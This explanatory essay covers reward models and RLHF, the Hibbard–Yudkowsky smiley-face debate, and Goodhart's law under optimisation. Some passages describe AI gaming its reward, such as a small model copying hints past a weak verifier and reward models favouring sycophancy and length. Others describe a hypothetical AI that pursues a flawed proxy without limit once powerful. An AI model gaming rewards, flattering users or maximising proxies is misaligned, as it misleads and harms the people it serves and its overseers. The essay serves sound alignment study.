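# Learning to Predict Ratings and Optimising for Them: What Training on Labelled Examples Does and Does Not Imply

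## Labelled examples and three claims that are often run together

Developers train many AI systems on examples that people have rated. A rater might label a photograph "happy" or give an answer seven out of ten. A program learns to predict such judgements on new examples, and developers often use its predictions to train a second system that writes answers or takes actions. Raters make some mistakes regularly enough that a program can learn those too. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued about how much that matters. Some expect a powerful system trained on ratings to pursue high ratings instead of what the ratings were meant to measure, with catastrophic results. Others reply that a system can learn to predict ratings without ever acting to obtain them.

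### How ratings train a system

A *labelled example* is an input paired with a *rating* (also called a label). Suppose the inputs are photographs of scenes such as a picnic, a funeral or a family in a traffic jam, and a person, the *grader*, marks each one "happy" or "unhappy". In other set-ups, the grader is a learned model or an automatic test. The *intended concept* is what the developers want the ratings to indicate, which here is whether the people in the scene really are happy. But the ratings they collect are the output of a *rating process*, which includes what the grader sees, how the grader judges it, and how the verdict is recorded. The grader sees only the photograph, so a couple who smiled for the camera in the middle of an argument will be marked happy.

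The model fitted to these labels is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a scene and outputs a probability *p* that the grader marked the scene "happy". A formula called the loss gives each prediction a penalty of −log *p* if the recorded rating was "happy" and −log(1 − *p*) if it was "unhappy". For a scene marked "happy", the penalty is about 0.01 if the model gave a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. Training works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average penalty, makes the change, and repeats this a very large number of times. The result is a *rating predictor*. The calculation compares the model's output only with the recorded rating, not with happiness itself.

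A rating predictor scores scenes and does not make any. To get a system that makes them, developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out various outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and training shifts the parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages. A model first produces several outputs for the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then fit a rating predictor to those preferences, commonly by giving every output a score such that the gap between two scores fixes the odds that a grader prefers one to the other (a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%). Because these scores will serve as rewards, the predictor now goes by the name of *reward model*. In the last stage the developers train the *policy*, the model that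 chooses the outputs, to earn a higher average score. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training penalises that change. In the running example, the policy writes descriptions of scenes, the reward model estimates how likely a grader is to call each one happy, and training makes descriptions with high scores more common.

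Much of the dispute depends on what "optimising hard" means. To optimise is to search for whatever scores highest, and *optimisation pressure* is how intensive that search is, for instance how many candidates it compares. Suppose one scene in ten thousand has an oddity that makes the predictor score it above every scene of real happiness. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten random scenes will produce an odd one about once in a thousand attempts, but with the same predictor, choosing from a hundred thousand will produce one almost every time. A capable agent that plans its actions in the world can search more widely still, among possibilities that nobody had in mind when the grader was marking photographs.

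### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The happy and unhappy labels come from a proposal that predates the modern pipeline but has much the same structure. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) considered how to make machines far cleverer than people safe to live with. He thought laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots would not work, because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have values instead, amounting to love for all humans. His plan was to build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire what they had learned into more capable machines as their innate emotions. Human happiness would reinforce those machines' behaviour and unhappiness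 would discourage it. Hibbard saw a danger in machines that valued only the population's average happiness, since the deaths of unhappy people might raise it, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), thought the plan would be fatal. In a May 2003 mailing-list message, he objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such values just as well as happy people, and that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace humans with mannequins. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes the message and replies that any real intelligence builds a model of the world, and that such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom and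 friends. Hibbard wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values and had never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky used smiley faces instead of mannequins in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If an AI with that network for its values had the power, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this scenario was self-contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

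Yudkowsky replied that being able to tell two things apart does not settle which of them the AI's values will count. In *Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the mistake looks stupid only by the standard of what the programmers wanted, because the AI's own standard is the classification it learned and it has no other by which to judge that classification foolish. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the point more carefully. Its example is a training set in which a few smiles are labelled positive, while frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. The AI later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. It could group the molecular faces with the smiles or with the cats, and either grouping would fit every label the programmers gave. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536)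 ways to divide them into two classes. Which division a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way and not another.

The essay ends with a different failure, which is easy to confuse with the molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky supposed that the AI did acquire exactly the concept of a human smile that Hibbard had in mind. It would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way of producing smiles. Once it was strong enough, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles. This AI has learned the labelled category perfectly and pursues it without limit, whereas the one that makes molecular smiley faces has learned the wrong category.

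Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that an AI of his design would maximise its reinforcement by altering people so that they were easier to satisfy. He did not concede the point about smiley faces, but he declared the older argument moot. By then he and Yudkowsky both assumed that the machine would pursue whatever its values rewarded. That was a natural assumption for Hibbard's design, because the designers were to install the recogniser as the machine's values. His concession does not bear on the separate question of whether training on ratings is enough to give a system such a drive.

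### Point 20 and Wentworth's observation

Yudkowsky returned to human ratings in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In point 20, he writes that human operators are "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that faithfully learns a function from their feedback has learned "an unfaithful description of human preferences". If a system were to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators", he writes, the operators would die. The referent is whatever the rewards in fact track, rather than what the operators hoped they would track. He considers this a fact about the environment and not about any particular AI, because the best explanation of how people answer also predicts their mistakes, including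 the higher scores they give in the cases that fool them.

Eli Tyre reread the list a year later and accepted that a reward model fitted to biased ratings would be wrong in places, and that some value would be lost there, but could not see why a model that is a little off in a predictable direction would kill anybody. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is Tyre's written exchange about this with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In it, Tyre imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations that Tyre would call happy, such as picnics, water parks and reading on a rainy day, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. Tyre asked whether the AI wouldn't then pick up a pretty good concept of happiness.

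In his reply, Wentworth wrote that point 20 on its own is "totally compatible" with the claim that someone could train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy humans, ask it for more of the happy kind, and find that this just works. He did not believe it would work, and was sure that Yudkowsky did not either. But point 20 is about what happens if an AI optimises hard for the ratings people assign, and it leaves open whether an AI trained on the labelled examples would do that.

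### The three claims

Wentworth's remark becomes easier to use once the pieces have numbers.

- **Claim 1.** The best predictor of human ratings reproduces the raters' systematic errors.
- **Claim 2.** A capable system that optimises hard for human ratings brings disaster.
- **Claim 3.** Training on human ratings produces a system that optimises hard for those ratings.

Point 20 contains the first two claims. They do not imply that training a capable system on human ratings brings disaster, though readers often take this fourth claim from it. Imagine a system trained on the happy and unhappy scenes that predicts the grader's marks perfectly, including those for couples who smile in the middle of an argument. Asked for more happy scenes, it produces ordinary ones like those in its training set, such as picnics and birthday parties. Claim 1 is true of this system's predictions. Claim 2 may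 also be true, but it is about systems that optimise hard for ratings, and this one does not, so no disaster follows. Similarly, a pollster can forecast an election precisely, including the votes of people who misread the ballot paper, without trying to change the result.

Claim 3 would close the gap, since it puts the trained system into the class that claim 2 describes. But "optimises for ratings" can mean two different things. During reinforcement learning, the *training process* searches for parameters that earn high scores, which is true by construction and undisputed. Claim 3 is that the *trained system* will then run its own search with high ratings as its *target*, the thing its plans and choices are directed at. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring the second from the first. In point 16 of the MIRI list, he argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not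 create an AI that keeps pursuing that loss function in new circumstances. His example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures who mostly do not aim at it.

So Yudkowsky is not relying on claim 3, at least in any simple form, and he still expects disaster. In point 33 he says that an AI's thoughts will not be built from the concepts people use and will be "utterly alien". Wentworth takes him to expect that an AI trained on the happy scenes would form no human-like concept of happiness and would end up directed at some alien concept instead. On that view, refuting claim 3 would not be reassuring, because an AI can be dangerous without caring about ratings.

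Wentworth accepts claim 3, or something close to it. He thinks an AI probably would form a roughly human concept of happiness from learning about the world, without any labels. But he distinguishes having a concept from having it as a target. He expects the AI's planning to aim at its concept of the rating process, because he thinks pursuing ratings would have been rewarded more wherever ratings and happiness differed in training. He adds that things might turn out all right if developers somehow did make the concept of happiness itself the target.

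The third position is Wentworth's best reconstruction of what Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks. On this account, some of the AI's thinking forms around the intended concept of happiness, and its planning or habits of behaviour also happen to become directed at that concept rather than at the labels or something alien. Training on the happy scenes would then have worked, even though the labels still contained all the grader's mistakes.

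## What a model learns when it learns to predict ratings

Claim 1 is that the best predictor of human ratings reproduces the raters' systematic errors. This mostly follows from a short statistical argument, as long as "best" means the lowest average penalty on ratings of the same kind and the model has enough data and flexibility to achieve it. How much this matters depends on how large the errors are, which is partly a question for psychology.

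### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose graders score the happiness of each scene from 0 to 10 instead of marking it "happy" or "unhappy". We can split the rating *y* of a scene *x* into three parts:

y = v(x) + b(x) + noise

Here v(x) is the score the scene deserves under the intended concept, and b(x) is the graders' systematic error on that scene. The noise varies between graders and occasions and averages to zero. If the couple who smile for the camera in the middle of an argument deserve a 3, and the smiles regularly add 4 points, individual graders will give them a 6, 7 or 8, and the average will settle at 7.

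A common way to fit numerical scores is to penalise the model by the square of the gap between its prediction and the rating. If the model predicts *f* for this scene, its expected penalty is:

(f − v − b)² + variance of the noise

The model's prediction doesn't affect the variance, so the average penalty is lowest when the squared term is zero. This happens at f = v + b, which here is 7. Predicting 3, the right answer, adds 16 to the average penalty. Ten thousand more ratings of the photograph would keep the average closer to 7 rather than move it towards 3. Similarly, the logarithmic penalty for "happy" and "unhappy" labels is lowest when the predicted probability of "happy" equals the share of graders who say "happy".

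An error counts as noise or as part of b depending on how it is distributed, so the same cause can produce either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers graders whose judgement shifts with stress or fatigue. If those shifts are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as noise and average out as labels accumulate. If working conditions push judgements in one direction for months, the shift remains after averaging and becomes part of b, even when the graders never influence each other. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data showing that such shifts occur.

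A similar result holds when graders compare answers instead of scoring them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses questions in which the user has stated a false belief, and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can match the labellers' preferences exactly. Whether the reward then favours agreement on average depends on the average log-odds with which labellers pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The reward can therefore favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if labellers prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction to it 99% of the time, the agreeing answer is the favourite in nine of the ten pairings. The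 average log-odds are still slightly negative, so the reward favours correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief over answers that correct it. For each of many factual questions, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. This test measured the reward models, not the people who labelled their training data, so it does not prove where the bias came from. But earlier work they cite found that people prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception.

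Length is another example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers appear too often among the answers people prefer, which gives reward models a basis for treating length as quality. Replacing the human grader with a model does not necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma judged answers under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Real reward models can also be worse than v + b. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they sometimes favour superficial patterns over the qualities people value, so some of their errors go beyond the raters' own.

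### How far off ordinary raters are

Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests that ratings are only a little off. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he says that in many situations human ratings are predictably and spectacularly far from what people want. He lists some milder everyday cases to build intuition, several of them from memory, and some hold up better than others.

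One is a day at a theme park, where Wentworth says queueing takes up 95% of the day but about 30% of his memory of it. Psychologists have studied this kind of gap. Their peak-end rule holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments. Subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. They then chose which of the two trials to repeat. The rule predicts that they would choose the longer one, even though it contains more pain, because it ends less painfully.

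The peak-end rule has good support in general. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled the research and found a large peak-end effect, with a correlation of about 0.58, while the length of an experience made almost no difference. But *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the rule did much less well. For ordinary days, and for holidays of 2 to 16 days, people's average moment-to-moment feelings best predicted how they remembered the whole. A day at a theme park seems closer to a holiday than to holding a hand in cold water, so Wentworth's overall rating of the day may be closer to his average feeling during it than his memory of the queues suggests.

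Wentworth also recalls that a crippling injury or the death of a loved one affects long-term happiness much less than people expect. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, supports his point about expectations, reporting that outsiders consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are. A popular version of the idea, that people adapt to almost anything, relies on a 1978 comparison of lottery winners, paralysed accident victims and a control group. The chapter notes that the study had small samples, took only one measurement and was never replicated. Later surveys that followed people for years in Germany and Britain found moderate to large drops in life satisfaction after the onset of disability, with little recovery, though many of those people were older and in declining health anyway.

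The evidence on bereavement is more consistent with adaptation. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that widowed people in a long-running German survey eventually adapt completely, though this does not show that they do.

The finding about disability fits the running example closely, because the graders in the example are outsiders looking at other people's lives. A grader shown a photograph of a person in a wheelchair at a birthday party may mark it lower than the person in the picture would, in which case b is negative for the scene. If graders do this regularly, a model trained on their marks will learn to do it too.

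The evidence for the other two cases is weaker. Wentworth remembers reading that commute length matters far more to happiness than people think. *Commuting and wellbeing* (Chatterjee, Chng and colleagues, 2020) reports that people's mood is lower during the commute than during other daily activities, and that longer journeys are less satisfying. But research had not established a consistent link with overall life satisfaction, and commuters generally seem to balance the journey successfully against its benefits. Wentworth also says that many people do not notice when they are "hangry", or irritable from hunger. In *Hangry in the field* (Swami, Hochstöger and colleagues, 2022), 64 people reported on themselves five times a day for three weeks, and they reported more anger when they were hungrier. But *Glucose levels are associated with mood* found that hunger lowers mood through the conscious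 feeling of being hungry, which is evidence against a mostly hidden influence. People could still notice that they are hungry and blame their bad mood on something else.

b also depends on what the developers meant to measure and how they asked. In a randomised experiment described in the Replication Index chapter, very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received prefabricated houses. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up, but the gain in their satisfaction with their quality of life had vanished within about 28 months. The chapter argues that the overall rating is a misleading measure of what the houses achieved, because people stop noticing a stable home and don't think of it when asked about life in general. Smaller changes in wording also matter. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depend on whether the question about past well-being is general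 or specific. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predict how strongly they will feel about an event more accurately than how they will feel "in general".

Raters make regular errors, some of them large, though psychologists know less about the size of these errors than Wentworth's list suggests. None of the everyday cases shows spectacularly wrong ratings, and Wentworth did not claim that they did. Claim 1 requires only that the errors be regular.

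### One hundred scenes

The squared-error argument assumes unlimited ratings. With a finite set, a learner might reasonably treat a few odd labels as mistakes and keep the intended concept. A small example shows when that would be the better choice.

Suppose developers have 100 labelled scenes. In 90 of them, the label agrees with the intended concept. The other 10 show unhappy people with staged smiles, and the raters labelled all 10 "happy". A function that reproduces the raters' labels, including these errors, scores 100 out of 100, while one that follows the intended concept scores 90.

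Accuracy alone is a crude test, because a flexible enough function can match any labels by memorising them. A fairer test also penalises complexity. Suppose you had to send the labels to someone who already has the scenes. You could describe a function, then correct it wherever its output differs from the label. The *minimum description length* principle is to prefer the function that makes the whole message shortest, measured in bits (binary digits).

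If you send the intended concept and treat the mismatches as random noise at a rate of 10%, each label costs an amount known as the binary entropy of 0.1:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so H(0.1) ≈ 0.469

For 100 labels, that is about 47 extra bits. Most of them specify which ten scenes are the exceptions, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten out of a hundred.

The rating function needs no corrections, but it takes longer to describe because you have to describe both the intended concept and the raters' mistake of counting staged smiles as happy. If describing the mistake takes fewer than 47 bits, the rating function gives the shorter message. Suppose the recipient already has a numbered list of a million features that scenes can have, including "staged smile". Pointing to one item takes about 20 bits. If saying what to do with it takes another 5, describing the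 mistake takes about 25 bits, well under 47.

This works only because the mistake has a pattern. If the ten wrong labels were scattered at random, a function could match them only by listing them, which would save nothing and wouldn't help with new scenes.

If only one label in the hundred is wrong, keeping the intended concept takes about 8 extra bits, fewer than the 25 needed to describe the mistake. A learner that minimised description length would therefore treat the wrong label as noise and learn the intended concept.

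The intended concept loses this advantage as the data grow. The mistake has to be described only once, however many scenes there are, but the extra bits needed without that description increase with every label. At the same 1% error rate, the rating function gives the shorter total description at a little over 300 scenes, and with 1,000 scenes the intended concept needs 81 extra bits. This is a problem for Tyre's suggestion of giving an AI a trillion examples. Even if only one label in a million were wrong, the intended concept would need about 21 million extra bits, and very few human mistakes take that many bits to describe. More data of the same kind favours the rating function, though a different kind, such as labels from graders who know about the argument, could change the result by changing b.

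If the set contains no staged smiles, the intended concept and the rating function give the same output on all 100 scenes, so the labels can't distinguish between them. They would still give different outputs on staged smiles later. Wentworth accepts a similar point about what an AI ends up wanting. He says that even with omniscient raters, the AI could want either happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans, and other factors, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, would have to settle which. In this example, simplicity favours the intended concept because the rating function is the same concept with a mistake added, but that depends on how the example is set up. A cruder rule, such as "people are showing their teeth", might also fit all 100 labels, and it is shorter than any decent account of happiness.

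These bit counts are only an illustration. Training a neural network does not involve measuring the length of a message. Networks often find simple patterns before complicated ones, but the order follows description length loosely at best. The figure of 300 scenes is therefore not a prediction about any real system. The general comparison does carry over: learning the error takes a fixed effort, while the penalty for ignoring it keeps growing.

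### Ratings do not show where they are wrong

A model can learn to predict v + b very accurately, but the ratings determine only the sum, so no one can tell from them how much of a rating is the true score, v, and how much is error, b. If the quarrelling couple get 7 on average, a true score of 3 with an error of 4 fits the ratings just as well as a true score of 7 with no error.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a result of this kind about reinforcement learning. In the training they study, an automatic test called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by running a program on a few test cases. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as programs that would fail on cases the test leaves out. They ask whether someone with a complete record of the training could find the wrong answers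 that earned a reward. The record includes every question, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters at each step.

The proof compares a situation in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The same model starts in both, with the same random choices. It gets the same question and produces the same answer, the verifier returns the same reward, and the parameters change in the same way, so every later step matches too. Because the two records are identical, any alarm computed from the record goes off in both situations or in neither. Its chance of detecting wrong answers in the second situation therefore equals its chance of raising a false alarm in the first.

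Moya and colleagues extend this in two ways. Even if you know that some accepted answers are wrong, no method that uses only the record can guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. No change to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer correct ones.

The result holds only if the verifier and the questions stay fixed and the record contains no other evidence about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues also rule out only very strong guarantees, which would have to hold for every way of dividing accepted answers into right and wrong that fits the verifier's rewards. Most of those divisions are absurd. A programmer who knows what the accepted programs are for will find bugs by reading them, and someone who knows about staged smiles could pick out suspicious photographs. The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct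 answer matters less, because dropping it only adds more possibilities to tell apart.

An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, shows how large the gap can get. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong at the beginning and right at the end, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, so it could already copy the hint. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct, and used the results to steer the updates. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2%, and auditing only a quarter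 of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The audits helped because they supplied information about v that the rewards alone did not contain.

### What a rating predictor contains

A model that predicts v + b may still compute v. Raters are right most of the time, so whether people are happy predicts their ratings well. One compact way to predict ratings is to estimate how happy the people are and then adjust for staged smiles. A model that did this would represent the intended concept, even though its output included the raters' mistakes.

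A predictor need not represent happiness at all, though. The grader in the example sees only a photograph, so the predictor could go straight from smiles and postures to a score. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* made the related objection that any function can be written as another function plus an "error", since the error is just the difference between them. Writing a flawed measure as the true value plus an error can therefore wrongly suggest that the measure contains the true value everywhere, only slightly disturbed. Another commenter replied that a measure trained to approximate the true value will match it because of real features in the data, not by coincidence. That seems right for scenes like the training examples, where smiles and happiness mostly go together, but it gives less assurance about unfamiliar scenes. To find out whether a particular network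 computes v, someone would have to look inside it, because the formula v + b describes only its output.

A rating predictor does not pursue anything, whatever it contains. A model that gives the quarrelling couple a 7 has accurately predicted a mistaken grader's rating. Its calculation does not compare possible actions or favour outcomes with more staged smiles. The mistake affects something beyond the prediction only if a person or another program uses the number to make a choice.

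## What happens when predicted ratings are maximised

The simplest way to choose outputs with a rating predictor is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model generates n candidates, the predictor scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is a search for high predicted ratings even if the model that generates the candidates is not itself optimising for them. Increasing n makes the search more intensive, which can make the winning score a worse guide to quality. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

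### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose the candidates are descriptions of scenes, and the true value of a scene is how happy the people in it are. Among ordinary candidates, true value follows a standard normal distribution, so it averages 0 and about two-thirds of scenes fall between −1 and 1. The predictor scores these exactly right. But one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, such as a crowd of miserable people with fixed grins. The predictor gives each exploit a score of 10, although its true value is −5.

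The predictor is off by 15 points on 0.1% of candidates, so its average error is 0.015 points. A test on 100 random scenes has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. The table shows what happens when a developer uses the predictor to pick the best of n candidates.

| Candidates compared (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
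| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With 100 candidates, there is a 90.5% chance that none is an exploit, and the best ordinary scene is then worth about 2.5 on average. In the other 9.5% of cases, an exploit is chosen and the result is −5. The average result is 0.905 × 2.5 − 0.095 × 5, or about 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the best ordinary scene is a little better, at 3.2, but an exploit is usually chosen instead.

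True value peaks at about 1.9, when n is around 55. The score keeps rising after that, so a developer who watched only the score would think the results were still improving.

### Generalisation, not approximation

In the exchange with Wentworth, Tyre raised the concern that a slightly inaccurate reward model should lead to only a small loss of value. Wentworth agrees, provided that the error is small *everywhere*. Suppose the score is always within ε of the true value. Let A be the candidate with the highest true value and B the one with the highest score. B's true value is at most ε below its score, B's score is at least as high as A's, and A's score is at most ε below A's true value. So B's true value is at most 2ε below A's, however many candidates the search compares.

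The exploit example has a tiny average error, but its largest error is 15, so the winner is only guaranteed to be within 30 points of the best, which is useless here. The average error weights each mistake by how often it occurs, so it doesn't reflect the effect of a search that selects the highest scores, including any that are high by mistake.

Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. A predictor trained on photographs of picnics and funerals may approximate happiness very well on similar photographs but fail completely on scenes unlike any in the training set. Making it more accurate on picnics would not help with the unfamiliar scenes.

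Requiring the error to be small everywhere is enough for safety, but stricter than necessary. Thomas Kwa, who has studied the problem mathematically with Drake Thomas, pointed out that hard selection can do well even if errors can be arbitrarily large, as long as large errors are harder to find than large amounts of real value.

### Light and heavy tails

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, worked out when this happens. They write the score as

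U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. They model optimisation as keeping only the candidates whose score is above some threshold, and then ask what happens to the average V of those candidates as the threshold goes up. Their main results assume that X is independent of V, which means that knowing how good a candidate is tells you nothing about how wrong its score is.

The result depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has light tails. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 in 100 are at least 5 above it. Going further out in either V or X quickly becomes very improbable, so the likeliest way to get a very high total is to have a fairly high V and a fairly high X. If both are normal with an average of zero, the expected true value of a candidate with score u is:

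u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, a candidate that scores 8 is worth 4 on average. The score is too high, but selecting for higher scores still increases true value on average. Thomas and Kwa proved more generally that if large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

A distribution has heavy tails if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is an example, so if two strangers have a hundred million dollars between them, one of them probably has nearly all of it. When the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value V, very high scores come almost entirely from error, and the average V of the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that selection ends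 up giving no improvement, not that it does harm. If error and value are independent, selecting for a high score can't make the expected value worse than average.

In the exploit example it does get worse than average, even though the error never exceeds 15 and so has no heavy tail. This happens because the only candidates with a large error are also terrible, which breaks the independence assumption.

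A reviewer of the analysis objected to the assumption of independence. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, the reviewer wrote, but not in a world with far more inanimate copies of humans than actual humans. Similarly, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally good evidence of its quality, but not if the proposal contains extremely clever manipulation. In both cases the proxy works in the situations that led people to choose it and fails in others, so its errors depend on the situation, unlike random noise.

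Thomas and Kwa accepted that independence is a strong assumption, but replied that others had already shown how optimising for one thing can ruin another, and that they wanted to know whether selection could fail even when the error was unrelated to value. They expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions, but it is not enough to assume that the error averages zero at every level of true value. Suppose the true value V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. This meets the weaker assumption, and the score is perfect for the best candidates. Yet to score above 10, a mediocre candidate needs an error of at least 9, which happens a few times in a million, while a candidate worth more than 10 turns up less than once in 10^23. Almost all candidates who score above 10 are therefore mediocre,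 and however high the threshold, their expected true value gets no higher than about 1. If the error had the same spread for every candidate, the expected true value would rise without limit as the threshold rose.

So the tails matter, but light tails alone don't make hard selection safe. In practice, safety depends on which candidates get the large errors, and we can't determine that from the theory.

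### The rise and fall in experiments

In an early demonstration with language models, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train policies that summarise Reddit posts. Moderate optimisation worked well. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

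Stiennon and colleagues then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. As the penalty was relaxed, people at first liked the policies' summaries more. After a point people liked them less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. Some of the over-optimised summaries they published contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

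Human comparisons are expensive, so it is hard to trace such a curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every stage.

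They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it deteriorates. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

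Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods, so they were less prone to over-optimisation. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating this result to policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

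The fall in the gold score also suggests that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers moving outside the range the proxy had learned to score. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep giving them higher scores even after extra length had stopped helping.

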